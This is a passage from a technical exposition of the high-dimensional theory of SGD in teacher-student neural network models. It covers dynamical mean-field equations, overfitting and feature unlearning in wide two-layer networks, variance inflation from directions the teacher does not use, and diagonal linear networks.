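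Two students can therefore have the same overlaps with the teacher and still take different average steps on the same data set, because their training histories differ. If one has already trained on these examples and the other has trained on different ones, the first makes smaller errors on them, so they change its weights less. The small changes on the other $n - 1$ examples also matter because there are so many of them. They alter later steps, which in turn affect example $i$.

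Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) keeps track of this history. It comes from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions. It follows one typical coordinate of the weight vector and one typical training example, each as a random process, and represents everything else by a few deterministic functions of time. Mignacco and colleagues applied it to SGD in 2020, for batches that contain a fixed fraction of the data set. Celentano, Cheng and Montanari proved it for gradient flow in 2021. In 2026, two independent papers extended the proof to small batches. Nishiyama and Imaizumi did so for stochastic gradient flow, and Fan and Wang for both stochastic gradient flow and SGD.

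### The teacher as coordinates that never move

The general theorem of Nishiyama and Imaizumi describes a parameter with $d$ rows and a fixed number of columns, and contains no teacher. The parameter's updates are inputs multiplied by a smooth function $\ell$ of the projections and a noise variable.

The teacher $\theta^*$ enters the model as extra columns of the parameter. For a student with one hidden unit, the combined parameter $(\theta, \theta^*)$ has two columns, and each input has two projections, $x\cdot\theta$ and $x\cdot\theta^*$. The function $\ell$ then has two components, one per column. The first is the usual loss derivative and the second is zero, so $\theta^*$ keeps its initial value throughout training.

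Gradient descent on the combined parameter would also move the teacher, since the loss depends on $x\cdot\theta^*$. The theorem does not require the updates to be the gradient of any loss, so the teacher's component of the update can be set to zero. The planted case then follows from the general theorem without a new proof. The only extra conditions are that $\theta^*$ is independent of the inputs, the label noise and the student's starting point, and that the distribution of its entries converges to a limit as $d$ grows.

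### The equation for one typical coordinate

Take a student with one hidden unit and no regularisation. Let $\theta^t$ be one typical entry of its weight vector at time $t = \eta k/d$, after $k$ steps, and let $\theta^*$ now stand for the teacher's entry in the same position. In the high-dimensional limit,

$$\frac{d\theta^t}{dt} = -\Gamma(t)\,\theta^t - \int_0^t R_\ell(t,s)\,\theta^s\,ds - R_\ell(t,*)\,\theta^* + u^t.$$

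We can derive the four terms by working out how a single coordinate affects its own drift. Under gradient flow, coordinate $j$ moves at the rate $-\frac1\delta\sum_i x_{ij}\,\ell_i$, where $\delta = n/d$. The coordinate contributes $x_{ij}\theta_j$ to the prediction on example $i$. If a small shift in the prediction changes $\ell_i$ by $\Gamma$ times that shift on average, the coordinate adds $-\frac1\delta\sum_i x_{ij}^2\,\Gamma\,\theta_j$ to its own drift. The $n$ squares have average size $1/d$, so they sum to $\delta$ and the added drift is $-\Gamma\theta_j$. This is the restoring term, which pulls the coordinate towards zero if $\Gamma$ is positive, as it always is for squared loss with a linear student.

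The integral is the memory term. The coordinate's value at an earlier time $s$ also changed the loss derivatives, which changed the other weights, and those weights still affect the loss derivatives at time $t$.

The teacher enters the drift through the term $-R_\ell(t,*)\,\theta^*$. Each entry $\theta_j^*$ contributes $x_{ij}\theta_j^*$ to the teacher's projection on example $i$, which shifts the labels and hence the loss derivatives. In the general theorem, the extra column would have its own restoring and memory terms. But $\theta^*$ is constant in time, so it comes out of the integral and the two terms combine into a single coefficient.

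This is the only term that can create a correlation between the student's entry and the teacher's from a random start. With squared loss, its coefficient at time zero is minus the product of the average slopes of the teacher's and student's activation functions. This coefficient is therefore zero when the teacher's information exponent is 2 or more, though repeated draws can soon make it nonzero if the generative exponent is 1.

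Finally, $u^t$ is the part of the sum that does not depend on coordinate $j$. It is a sum of $n$ small, nearly independent terms, so it is Gaussian. Without sampling noise, its variance is the mean of $\ell^2$ divided by $\delta$. The label errors and the rest of the teacher affect $u^t$ through $\ell$.

### One typical example, and what makes the system close

To find these coefficients, the theory needs the distribution of $\ell$ on the training data. Let $r^t$ be the student's prediction on a typical training example, before its activation function, and $r^*$ the teacher's projection on the same example. Under stochastic gradient flow,

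$$r^t = w^t - \frac1\delta\int_0^t R_\theta(t,s)\,\ell^s\left(ds + \sqrt{\tau\delta}\,dB^s\right), \qquad r^* = w^*,$$

where $\ell^s$ is the loss derivative at $(r^s, r^*, z)$, $\tau = \eta/B$ is the temperature and $B^s$ is a Brownian motion. The Gaussian process $w^t$ is the prediction the student would make on this example if it had never trained on it. The integral is the accumulated effect of having trained on it. The entire difference between training and test error therefore comes from the integral, which shrinks as $\delta$ grows.

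The remaining functions are averages over these two processes.

| Function | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $C_\theta(t,s)$ | mean of $\theta^t\theta^s$ | covariance of $w$ at two times |
| $C_\theta(t,*)$ | mean of $\theta^t\theta^*$ | overlap of student and teacher |
| $C_\ell(t,s)$ | mean of $\ell^t\ell^s$, plus sampling noise | $\delta$ times the covariance of $u$ |
| $R_\theta(t,s)$ | mean of $\partial\theta^t/\partial u^s$ | effect at time $t$ of a small push to the weight at time $s$ |
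| $R_\ell(t,s)$ | mean of $\partial\ell^t/\partial w^s$ | effect at time $t$ of a small shift in the prediction at time $s$ |
| $R_\ell(t,*)$ | mean of $\partial\ell^t/\partial w^*$ | effect of a small, permanent shift in the teacher's projection |
| $\Gamma(t)$ | mean of $\partial\ell^t/\partial r^t$ | immediate effect of a shift in the prediction |

$C$ denotes correlation functions and $R$ denotes response functions. The system is self-consistent because these functions and the two processes determine each other. A computer can solve it by starting from a guess, simulating many random paths, recalculating the averages and repeating until they stop changing. Fan and Wang use 10,000 paths.

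For a given set of functions, the coordinate equation is linear in $\theta$, no matter how nonlinear the student is. If training starts from zero, each student weight is therefore a multiple of the teacher's weight in the same position, plus independent Gaussian noise. The nonlinearity affects the size of the multiple and of the noise only through the process for the example.

### A check on squared loss

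For a linear student with squared loss, $\ell = r - r^* - z$. The immediate effect $\Gamma$ is 1, and since $\ell$ depends only on the difference between $r$ and $r^*$, a permanent shift in the teacher's projection has the opposite effect to a permanent shift in the student's. So

$$R_\ell(t,*) = -1 - \int_0^t R_\ell(t,s)\,ds,$$

and the coordinate equation becomes

$$\frac{d\theta^t}{dt} = -(\theta^t - \theta^*) - \int_0^t R_\ell(t,s)\,(\theta^s - \theta^*)\,ds + u^t.$$

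Everything except the noise now depends on the student's error $\theta - \theta^*$. The first term is the drift of one-pass SGD. The memory term opposes this drift because $R_\ell(t,s)$ is negative, starting at $-1/\delta$ immediately after a perturbation. A student that has trained on an example makes a smaller error on it than on a fresh one, so the training data pull the student towards the teacher less strongly than fresh data would.

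In the running example of linear regression, with $\rho^2 = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\delta = 2$, the fraction of the teacher's entry still missing from the average student entry is the average of $e^{-xt}$ over the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. At $t = 2$ this fraction is 0.27, twice the $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ for unlimited data. Without sampling noise, a student entry at that time is $0.73\,\theta^*$ plus Gaussian noise with a variance of about 0.14. Label errors contribute 0.08 of this variance, and the teacher's other entries contribute 0.06 because the input coordinates in a finite sample are correlated by chance. The generalisation error is therefore $0.27^2 + 0.14 \approx 0.21$, which agrees with the formula for $R_0$ in the section on linear regression. Nishiyama and Imaizumi do the same reduction with sampling noise and recover the Volterra equations.

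### Jumps instead of Brownian motion

The Brownian motion in the equation for $r^t$ comes from stochastic gradient flow. Fan and Wang prove that for SGD, a Poisson process replaces it. In the notation used here, $\frac1\delta\left(ds + \sqrt{\tau\delta}\,dB^s\right)$ becomes $\tau\,dN^s$, where $N$ counts how many times SGD has drawn the example. $N$ jumps once per epoch on average, and an epoch lasts $\tau\delta$ in these time units. The same replacement applies in $C_\ell$ and the response functions.

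The two drivers have the same mean and covariance but behave differently on a single example. After one epoch, the number of times an example has been drawn has mean 1 and variance 1. The Brownian driver replaces this number with a normal variable of the same mean and variance, which is negative in 16 per cent of cases, as if SGD had undone a step on that example.

A simplified calculation shows when this matters. It assumes a linear student with squared loss and $\tau = 1$, so that one draw fits the label exactly, and ignores the effect of other examples. After one epoch of SGD, the error is zero on the 63 per cent of examples that have been drawn and unchanged on the other 37 per cent. Under stochastic gradient flow, no error is exactly zero, and the median error is 22 per cent of its initial value. The mean error and the mean squared error fall to 37 per cent of their initial values under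 both SGD and the flow. The mean cubed error also falls to 37 per cent under SGD, but does not fall at all under the flow.

For linear regression, Fan and Wang show that this difference does not affect the error curves, the overlap or the squared length of the weights. It does affect the distribution of individual predictions. In a simulation with $n = 8{,}000$, $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.8$ and exact labels, the curves for squared length, overlap and training loss nearly coincided, but the share of training predictions between $-1$ and 1 differed. A nonlinear loss derivative depends on the whole distribution of predictions, so the difference then also affects the overlap and the error.

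### Limits that recover the simpler theories

As $\tau$ goes to zero with $\delta$ fixed, SGD draws each example more often per unit of time, but each draw has a proportionally smaller effect. SGD's jumps become a smooth drift, the Brownian noise in stochastic gradient flow vanishes, and both systems reduce to the gradient-flow equations of Celentano and co-authors. In Fan and Wang's simulations of a tanh model, described below, SGD and stochastic gradient flow nearly agreed at $\eta = 0.5$, and the gap widened at $\eta = 1.25$ and $2.5$.

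If $\delta$ goes to infinity instead, repeated draws become rare and the integral in the equation for $r^t$ disappears, so training predictions have the same distribution as test predictions. The memory term disappears as well, and the coordinate equation becomes

$$d\theta^t = -\left(\Gamma(t)\,\theta^t + \Gamma^*(t)\,\theta^*\right)dt + \sqrt{\tau\,\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]}\;dW^t,$$

where $\Gamma^*$ is the mean derivative of $\ell$ with respect to the teacher's projection and $W$ is a Brownian motion. Multiplying by $\theta^*$ or by $\theta^t$ and averaging gives the overlap equations for one-pass SGD. In simulations with $d = 4{,}000$ and $\delta$ equal to 0.5, 1, 5 and 20, the overlap curves of multi-pass SGD approached the one-pass curve as $\delta$ increased. The coordinate equation also holds with a regulariser that acts on each weight separately. The overlap equations then no longer form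 a closed system in general, because they depend on the full distribution of the weights.

The noise in the one-pass coordinate equation is independent from one moment to the next, but multi-pass training reuses the same label errors, which give $u^t$ a component that pushes the weight in the same direction for a long time.

### What the theorems require

Both theorems assume that the input dimension and the number of examples grow in proportion, while the number of hidden units stays fixed. The inputs must have independent entries but don't have to be Gaussian. The loss derivative must be smooth and grow no faster than linearly in the student's prediction. These conditions exclude ReLU students, because their slope jumps, and phase retrieval with squared loss, because its loss derivative grows as the cube of the prediction.

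For nonlinear models with sampling noise, Nishiyama and Imaizumi guarantee a solution only up to a finite time, of order at least

$$T_* \gtrsim \frac{\delta^2}{\tau^2 M^7 m^2},$$

where $m$ is the number of columns in the parameter and $M$ bounds the rate at which the loss derivative and its own derivatives can change. Doubling the temperature divides this bound by 4, and doubling $M$ divides it by 128. The limit disappears if $\tau = 0$ or if the loss derivative is linear in the prediction, as in linear regression. They believe that a solution exists at all times in general, since stochastic gradient flow itself does not diverge in finite time under their assumptions, but they have not proved it. Fan and Wang do obtain a result for any fixed number of epochs, for both SGD and stochastic gradient flow. Neither theorem covers a number of epochs that grows with $d$, so the solution at which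 training finally settles is outside their scope.

### Tests on finite models

Nishiyama and Imaizumi tested their equations on logistic regression with $d = 1{,}024$ inputs and $n = 2{,}048$ examples. The teacher's entries were standard normal, and the labels were the sign of $x\cdot\theta^* + z$ with $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. This noise flips the sign of about 3 per cent of labels, so no student can have a lower error rate on fresh noisy labels. SGD used batches of 10, a small penalty on the squared length of the weights, and several learning rates. At each temperature, the training and test error rates, averaged over ten runs on independent data, lay close to the predicted curves.

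The theorem does not formally cover this model, because the label jumps from $-1$ to $1$ as the teacher's projection crosses $-z$. The derivative in $R_\ell(t,*)$ is zero everywhere except at the jump, but its average over examples is finite, which is the basis for using the equations here. The agreement suggests that the smoothness condition is stronger than necessary. It also shows that stochastic gradient flow can predict the error rate of real SGD well in a nonlinear model, at least at the temperatures tested.

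Fan and Wang chose settings in which the two should differ. They used $n = 8{,}000$, $d = 10{,}000$, a batch size of one, $\eta = 3.0$ and a small penalty on the squared weights. This learning rate exceeds the stability limit of 2 for linear regression with squared loss. They trained with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors below 1 and linear for larger ones, so one badly predicted example cannot cause an arbitrarily large step. After four epochs of SGD or stochastic gradient flow, they switched off the noise and continued with gradient flow until it converged. All curves are averages over ten trials.

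When student and teacher both used tanh activations, the two methods gave different squared lengths and overlaps during the four noisy epochs, but the values came together again afterwards. Both methods had probably reached regions that lead to similar minima of the training loss, and differed only in how they fluctuated around them. With a sine activation, the difference remained after the noise was gone. SGD ended with a higher overlap with the teacher and shorter weight vectors, so its direction was closer to the teacher's. DMFT predicted this difference, so it is a systematic effect of the jumps rather than an accident of particular runs.

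The form of the sampling noise can therefore affect which minimum a nonlinear student reaches, and different minima can generalise differently. This is impossible in linear regression, where noise cannot lower the expected test error. But the sine experiment compares two kinds of noise with the same mean and covariance, so it does not measure how much noise helps compared with no noise. It also uses only one model, at a very large learning rate.

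### Learning the teacher before fitting the noise

In the linear regression example, learning the teacher and fitting label noise overlap in time, so even the best stopping point is a compromise between the two. In wide networks, they can happen at different times. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) studies a single-index teacher with noisy labels and a student that averages the outputs of $K$ hidden units. Both layers learn, and the hidden weight vectors keep a fixed length. The number of training examples is a fixed fraction of the number of hidden-layer weights, with $n/(Kd) = 0.3$ in most of the cases shown, so the student has enough parameters to fit every label.

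They use gradient flow, so there is no sampling noise. The student's error on each training example is a random function of the weights. To follow training for much longer than the theorems above allow, they replace this function with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. DMFT is exact for this simplified model and gives explicit equations, which they solve as $d$ and then $K$ become large.

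If the output weights start at order 1, training has three stages. In the first, at times of order 1, the hidden units turn towards the teacher's direction, and training and test error fall together with a negligible gap between them. In the second, at times much longer than 1 but much shorter than $K$, the training error falls slowly and the test error stays roughly constant. Overfitting begins only in the third, at times of order $K$, when the training error goes to zero, the test error rises, and the hidden units lose their alignment with the teacher. Montanari and Urbani call this loss of alignment feature unlearning. It is a worse form of overfitting than in linear regression with more examples than weights, where the student keeps what it has learned of the teacher and merely adds fitted noise to it.

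The delay comes from the output weights. A 1996 theorem of Peter Bartlett shows that the student's capacity to fit pure noise is at most proportional to the average size of its output weights times $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $K = 512$ and $n/(Kd) = 0.3$, the factor $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.08, so a student with output weights of about 1 can fit very little noise. To fit all of it, the student needs output weights of order $\sqrt K$. When the labels are pure noise, the weights grow at a rate of about $1/\sqrt K$ for most of training until they reach this size, which therefore takes a time of order $K$.

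Montanari and Urbani confirmed this mechanism by fixing the output weights at $\gamma\sqrt K$ and training only the hidden layer on pure noise. Gradient flow reached zero training error when $\gamma$ was above a critical value, but below that value the error levelled off above zero. When the output weights are also trained, they grow slowly towards the critical value. At each moment, the training error is close to the level it would have reached with the output weights fixed at their current size.

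Starting with large output weights, of order $\sqrt K$, removes the useful first stage. The student then learns the best linear approximation to the teacher in a very short time, of order $1/K$. Afterwards its hidden weights move at right angles to the teacher's direction, so the training error falls but the test error does not improve. The student fits the nonlinear part of the teacher's function the same way it fits label noise. For the function in the main simulations, with the same activation in teacher and student, this part has a variance of 0.17, almost twice the label noise variance of 0.09. In a lecture on the work, *Dynamical phenomena in nonlinear learning*, Montanari (2025) concluded that good generalisation needs small initial output weights and early stopping, and remarked that practitioners often use the large initialisation.

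SGD runs on actual two-layer networks support the theory. With $d = 200$ and between 32 and 512 hidden units, training and test errors followed the predicted curves, even though the theory uses a Gaussian simplification and leaves out sampling noise. Wider networks began to overfit later, but the number of examples in this comparison grows in proportion to the width, so it does not show that adding units delays overfitting on a data set of fixed size. The analysis assumes that the teacher's function has a linear component (an information exponent of 1). Without one, the student would first need a search whose length grows with $d$.

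The proved results are weaker than the predictions. For bounded, smooth enough activation functions and small initial output weights, Montanari proves that the gap between test and training error at time $t$ is at most of order $t^2\sqrt{d/n}$. This rules out substantial overfitting up to a time of order $K^{1/4}$, well short of the predicted order $K$. A second theorem shows that the student follows gradient flow on the population risk during the first stage, but only up to a time that grows as the cube root of $\log K$. The predictions of a long plateau and late unlearning are therefore supported only by the simplified model and simulations.

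## Wide students and the directions the teacher does not use

A teacher with a single hidden direction uses one of the $d$ input directions. A student with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units has a million degrees of freedom in its first layer, and 999,000 of them lie in directions that have no effect on the labels. SGD still moves the student along these directions. In a narrow network, a few overlaps are enough to describe the result. When the width $K$ grows in proportion to $d$, the overlaps among the student's units form a growing matrix whose structure can raise the generalisation error.

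### Splitting each weight vector

Demir and Doğan study one-pass SGD in this limit, with both layers learning. The student's output is the average of $v_i\,g(w_i\cdot x)$ over its $K$ units. The labels are exact, so all the noise is sampling noise. For a teacher direction $\theta^*$ of length $\sqrt d$, they split each weight vector as

$$w_i = m_i\,\theta^* + w_i^\perp, \qquad m_i = \frac{w_i\cdot\theta^*}{d}.$$

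The number $m_i$ is the unit's overlap with the teacher, and $w_i^\perp$ is the part of the unit's weight vector perpendicular to the teacher. At random initialisation, $w_i^\perp$ makes up almost the whole vector.

The input splits in the same way, into the teacher's projection $\nu = x\cdot\theta^*$ and a remainder $x^\perp$, which is independent of $\nu$ for Gaussian inputs. With $e$ for the student's error on the current example, one step changes the unused part by

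$$\Delta w_i^\perp = -\frac{\eta}{K}\,u_i\,x^\perp, \qquad u_i = e\,v_i\,g'(w_i\cdot x).$$

All units move along the same vector $x^\perp$, each by its own amount $u_i$, so the change to the first layer is a rank-one matrix, the column $u$ times the row $x^\perp$. The row has no preferred direction and carries no information about the teacher, but the column depends on the teacher through the error $e$, which contains the label.

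Demir and Doğan let $\eta$ grow in proportion to $K$, so $\eta/K$ stays constant. By the scaling analysis of Veiga and colleagues, drift and noise then both remain in the equations.

### An even part and a coherent part

The covariance of these updates depends on the $K\times K$ matrix of averages $\langle u_iu_j\rangle$. Let $\mu_i(\nu)$ be the mean of $u_i$ over all inputs with the same teacher projection $\nu$, and let $\tilde u_i$ be the rest. The cross terms average to zero, which leaves

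$$\langle u_iu_j\rangle = \langle\mu_i\mu_j\rangle + \langle\tilde u_i\tilde u_j\rangle.$$

The $\tilde u_i$ vary with the projections $w_i^\perp\cdot x$. At the start of training, these projections are nearly independent for different units, because random vectors in high dimension are nearly orthogonal. The matrix of the $\tilde u_i$ is therefore close to diagonal, and its roughly equal eigenvalues form the bulk.

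The $\mu_i$ all depend on the same number $\nu$, so they rise and fall together. If the student underestimates large labels, for example, an input with a large label gives every unit a push at the same moment. For a given $\nu$ the error is roughly some value $\bar e(\nu)$ whatever $x^\perp$ is, so

$$\mu_i(\nu) \approx \bar e(\nu)\,\omega_i(\nu), \qquad \omega_i(\nu) = v_i\,\langle g'(w_i\cdot x)\rangle_\nu,$$

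where the average is over inputs with that $\nu$. The number $\omega_i$ measures how strongly the output responds to unit $i$.

The bulk and the coherent part both have a trace of order $K$. The bulk spreads it over $K$ eigenvalues of order 1, whereas the coherent part concentrates it in a few eigenvalues of order $K$. Demir and Doğan prove that almost all of the coherent part at each step comes from a small number of Hermite polynomials in $\nu$, each of which contributes one rank-one matrix. A teacher with several directions allows more of these terms.

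Their proof that the bulk is even is weaker than it looks, because the bound divides the squared deviation from an even matrix by $K^2$, and the full accumulated covariance, including the coherent part, satisfies the same bound. The simulations are better evidence, because in them the undivided deviation of the bulk shrinks as $d$ grows, while the coherent part stays the same size.

### How the spikes build up

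Let $\Sigma_{ij} = w_i^\perp\cdot w_j^\perp/d$ be the overlaps of the unused parts, and count time $t$ in units of $d$ steps. On average,

$$\frac{d\Sigma}{dt} = -\frac{\eta}{K}\,(J\Sigma + \Sigma J) + \left(\frac{\eta}{K}\right)^2\langle uu^\top\rangle,$$

where $J_{ij}$ is the average change in $u_i$ when the projection of unit $j$ shifts slightly. This is the equation for the student overlaps $Q$ in a two-layer network, restricted to the directions the teacher does not use.

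Successive inputs have unrelated $x^\perp$, so each $w_i^\perp$ follows something like a random walk. Because of the coherent part, the units partly share one walk, each scaled by its own $\omega_i$. This correlates their unused parts and gives $\Sigma$ a few eigenvalues far above the rest, which Demir and Doğan call spikes. These spikes carry no information about the label, unlike those that earlier work found after one very large gradient step, which typically lie in directions relevant to the teacher and help learning.

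The main measurement uses a ReLU student with $d = K = 1{,}000$, a tanh teacher, $\eta/K = 0.8$ and $2d$ examples. The largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ was about 4 at the start and $63.3 \pm 1.6$ after training, over five runs. The trained value is 0.063 per unit, which is only 5.5 per cent of the average variance of $w_i^\perp\cdot x$ but about 40 per cent of the average variance along the teacher's direction, the mean of $m_i^2$. When Demir and Doğan halved $d$ and $K$, the eigenvalue also fell by about half. Its value per unit therefore stayed nearly constant, so the large eigenvalue is not an artefact of small networks.

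### Why a shared random walk raises the error

The correct answer depends only on $\nu$. For a fixed $\nu$, any variation in the student's output is error, and the generalisation error is the squared gap between the mean output and the label plus the variance of the output, averaged over $\nu$. If the projections $w_i^\perp\cdot x$ are independent, averaging over $K$ units reduces this variance to order $1/K$. Correlations add approximately

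$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\omega_i\,\Sigma_{ij}\,\omega_j,$$

again averaged over $\nu$. This is of order 1 if a spike of order $K$ points along $\omega$, and the coherent pushes do point roughly along $\omega$.

If all output weights and slopes were 1 and the measured spike pointed exactly along $\omega$, the spike would add 0.063 to the error, while the independent part of the projections would add only 0.001. The network in the experiment has unequal output weights and slopes, so the real figure is different, but the comparison shows why a small share of the variance can matter.

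Demir and Doğan call the extra term variance inflation. They prove that, for an approximate predictor with an even bulk plus spikes, this term is never negative and is positive under a mild condition. But a variance cannot be negative, so this does not prove that SGD would reach a lower total error without the spikes. Removing them could also change the mean output.

They also prove that the test error depends on the unused parts only through $\Sigma$. If Gaussian noise with the same average effect replaces the real updates to those parts, the error curve stays the same in the limit, for any run whose length is proportional to $d$. The exact form of the sampling noise therefore does not matter here, unlike in the multi-pass experiment with sine activations.

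### Freezing the unused directions

To test whether training the unused directions helps, Demir and Doğan compared four ways of training a ReLU student on a tanh teacher, with $d = K = 300$ and $20d$ examples. Random features, which keep the first layer fixed, gave the highest final test error. Taking one large first-layer step and then freezing that layer gave a lower error, and ordinary SGD gave a lower one still. The error was lowest when the student's unused parts kept their initial directions while SGD trained their lengths, the overlaps $m_i$ and the output weights.

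The overlaps with the teacher grew at a similar rate in this student and under ordinary SGD, so its advantage did not come from learning the teacher's direction faster. Freezing removed the spikes, but it also stopped the lengths of the $w_i^\perp$ from growing as they do under SGD. The experiment therefore shows that training the unused directions hurt in this case, but not how much of the harm came from the spikes.

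Demir and Doğan also fixed the lengths and forced the $m_i$ to be proportional to the output weights. This cut the number of trained parameters from 90,300 to 301 but made hardly any difference to the results. It works because the two layers align early in training. While $m_i$ is small, the drift changes it in proportion to $v_i$. Since $m_i$ starts close to zero, the pattern of the output weights soon replaces its random initial values. They prove that the alignment takes at most about $K^{2/3}$ steps in an idealised model without spikes and with odd activations.

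The result has practical limits. The theorems require a bounded activation function with bounded first, second and third derivatives, which excludes the ReLU used in the freezing experiment. ReLU error curves still follow the Gaussian replacement closely, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary. Freezing only the unused directions requires knowing the teacher. Demir and Doğan suggest a low-rank update to frozen random features instead, which does not require that knowledge. A direction is also unused only for a particular task. If the task changes, the labels may start to depend on that direction, and structure that SGD has built there could help.

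### When the teacher is as wide as the student

In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt study a wide teacher. Teacher and student both have $K$ units, with $K/d$ fixed, and all output weights stay at $1/\sqrt K$. The teacher's weights are random, the labels are exact and every example is new. After each step, they rescale the student's weight matrix to a fixed overall norm.

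With 200 units there are 40,000 overlaps $R_{ij}$ between student and teacher units, so following each one is no longer much of a simplification. Zhou and colleagues follow the distribution of the overlaps through its moments

$$R_p = \frac1K\sum_{i,j}R_{ij}^{\,p},$$

and likewise $Q_p$ for pairs of student units and $T_p$ for pairs of teacher units. With the Hermite coefficients $c_p$ of the activation function, the generalisation error is exactly

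$$E = \sum_{p\ge1}\frac{c_p^2}{p!}\,\bigl(T_p - 2R_p + Q_p\bigr).$$

The first bracket is zero when the student's weight vectors have the same sum as the teacher's. The second is zero when both networks have the same $W^\top W$, where $W$ is the matrix of first-layer weights. Neither condition requires any student unit to resemble a teacher unit, because mixing the teacher's units by a rotation leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged. The student's units can therefore learn the linear and quadratic parts of the function collectively, and learning proceeds in stages.

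| Stage | What the student matches | Order of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | the sum of the weight vectors | $d/\eta$ |
| Quadratic | $W^\top W$ | $d^2/\eta$ |
| Specialisation | individual teacher units | $K^{1+r/2}\big/\,\eta\,(\log K)^{r/2-1}$ |

Here $r$ is the degree of the first non-zero Hermite component above the quadratic one. It is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. Odd functions such as tanh have no quadratic component, so they skip that stage.

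During the first two stages, the overlaps look like samples from a Gaussian distribution. If they are exactly Gaussian, their first and second moments determine all the higher ones, so the equations close on those two. In simulations with $K = 400$ and $d = 100$, the predicted error agreed closely with SGD up to the plateau before specialisation. For ReLU, the error formula gives 0.68 at a random start and 0.023 on this plateau, a drop of 97 per cent before any student unit has specialised to a teacher unit.

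The same stages appear in a theory without SGD. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) considers a student drawn from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over networks plausible given the data. With on the order of $d^2$ examples, this student matches the teacher's combined weights without recovering the individual units. It specialises only above a threshold.

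### How specialisation begins, and why noise interferes so little

Zhou and colleagues estimate when specialisation begins much as in the search for a single hidden direction, with $r$ in place of the information exponent. But each student unit can turn towards any of $K$ teacher units, so it starts from the largest of $K$ random overlaps, which is of order $\sqrt{(\log K)/K}$. The last row of the table gives their estimate without noise. With noise, the number of examples needed at the highest learning rate the noise allows is of order $K^r/(\log K)^{r-2}$. Up to logarithms, this is $K$ times the number for a single hidden direction, because each teacher unit contributes only a small part of the label.

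These estimates are unproved and assume that interactions with other units do not cancel the growth on average. Simulations up to $K = d = 560$ support them for $r$ from 3 to 6. Surprisingly, the onset of specialisation followed the noise-free prediction even at a fixed learning rate.

Zhou and colleagues propose quadratic shielding as the explanation. Noise constantly disturbs the linear and quadratic parts that the student has already learned, but the drift corrects these disturbances long before specialisation begins. Only movements that leave both parts intact last. Along these movements, the two parts contribute nothing to the gradient, so the remaining noise comes only from the weaker higher components. For ReLU, this raises the usable learning rate by a factor of about 75 without changing the exponent $r$.

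The derivation assumes this confinement, so they tested it. They trained 16 copies of a student from the same starting weights on different inputs and measured how far the overlaps drifted apart. Over short times, the spread grew in proportion to the square of the higher component's size. Over times longer than the quadratic stage takes to relax, it grew in proportion to its fourth power, as shielding predicts.

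How training ends depends on the activation function. Tanh students eventually align every unit with a teacher unit. ReLU has only even Hermite components beyond its linear part, so during specialisation a student unit is as likely to turn towards the negative of a teacher vector as towards the vector itself. If the output weights are fixed, a unit pointing the opposite way cannot reproduce its teacher unit, and the student gets stuck at a positive error. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work by Safran and Shamir where a few extra units overcame this obstacle. But extra units can raise the final error when labels are noisy.

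### Where the two regimes differ

Both studies let width grow with dimension, but Demir and Doğan keep the number of teacher directions fixed, so nearly all directions are unused. In most of the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, $K$ is at least $d$, so the teacher's weight vectors span the input space and no direction is unused.

They also treat noise differently. Zhou and colleagues let the learning rate $\eta$ go to zero as the networks grow, for example as $1/\log d$. The noise terms they leave out add up to order $\eta$ by the end of the quadratic stage, so their total vanishes in the limit. Noise matters again only during specialisation, where it limits the learning rate. In Demir and Doğan's setting, noise and drift stay comparable throughout training.

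In the equation for $\Sigma$, as in narrow networks, the ratio of noise to drift is proportional to $\eta/K$. Lowering the learning rate should therefore shrink the spikes even when the teacher is unknown, though training will need more examples, as it usually does at a lower rate.

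## A sparse teacher: when label noise improves generalisation

In the wide networks of the previous section, SGD noise raised the error by moving the student along directions that the teacher does not use. In some models, noise instead removes weights that the teacher does not use. The simplest is the diagonal linear network, where adding random errors to the labels during training can improve generalisation.

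### Many students fit the same data

A diagonal linear network predicts $x\cdot\theta$, like a linear student, but SGD trains two parameters for each weight:

$$\theta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2.$$

Some papers use the product $u_i v_i$, which is the same model after a change of variables. The network represents the same functions as linear regression but learns them differently, because each step changes $u_i$ and $v_i$ in proportion to their current size.

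Suppose that only $r$ of the teacher's $d$ weights are non-zero, and that there are fewer examples than weights. Infinitely many students then fit every label, and the training procedure determines which one SGD finds. (Input entries have variance 1 in this section, except in the high-dimensional limit below. With variance $1/d$, the labels of a teacher with a fixed number of non-zero weights would shrink as $d$ grows.)

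The size of the starting parameters already affects which solution training reaches. Let $u_i = v_i = \alpha$, so all weights start at zero. If $\alpha$ is large, the parameters barely change relative to their starting size. Gradient flow then behaves as in linear regression and ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which usually spreads the signal over all of them. If $\alpha$ is small, the parameters grow roughly exponentially, and those with the strongest signal reach full size while the rest are still negligible. Training then ends near the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which is usually sparse.

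Woodworth and colleagues proved in 2020 that gradient flow minimises a penalty that changes gradually from the first sum to the second as $\alpha$ shrinks. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2025) rederived this with dynamical mean-field theory and calculated the resulting test error. In their simulations with $d = 500$, half as many examples as weights, and about a tenth of the teacher's weights equal to 1, a smaller initialisation gave a lower test error. It also slowed training, both at the beginning and during the final exponential decay of the training error.

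### Fixed and fresh label errors

The theory of Nishiyama and Imaizumi allows for label errors, but these are fixed in the data set and do not make the student sparser. Fresh label noise is different because the trainer keeps the recorded labels but adds a new random error to a label each time SGD uses it. As in one-pass SGD, these errors affect only the noise term, so they do not change which students fit the data.

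With unlimited data, only one $\theta$ minimises the population risk, so one-pass SGD cannot benefit from fresh label noise. Such noise can help only when examples are limited and SGD reuses them. The results below also assume that the recorded labels are exact.

### Two weights and one parcel

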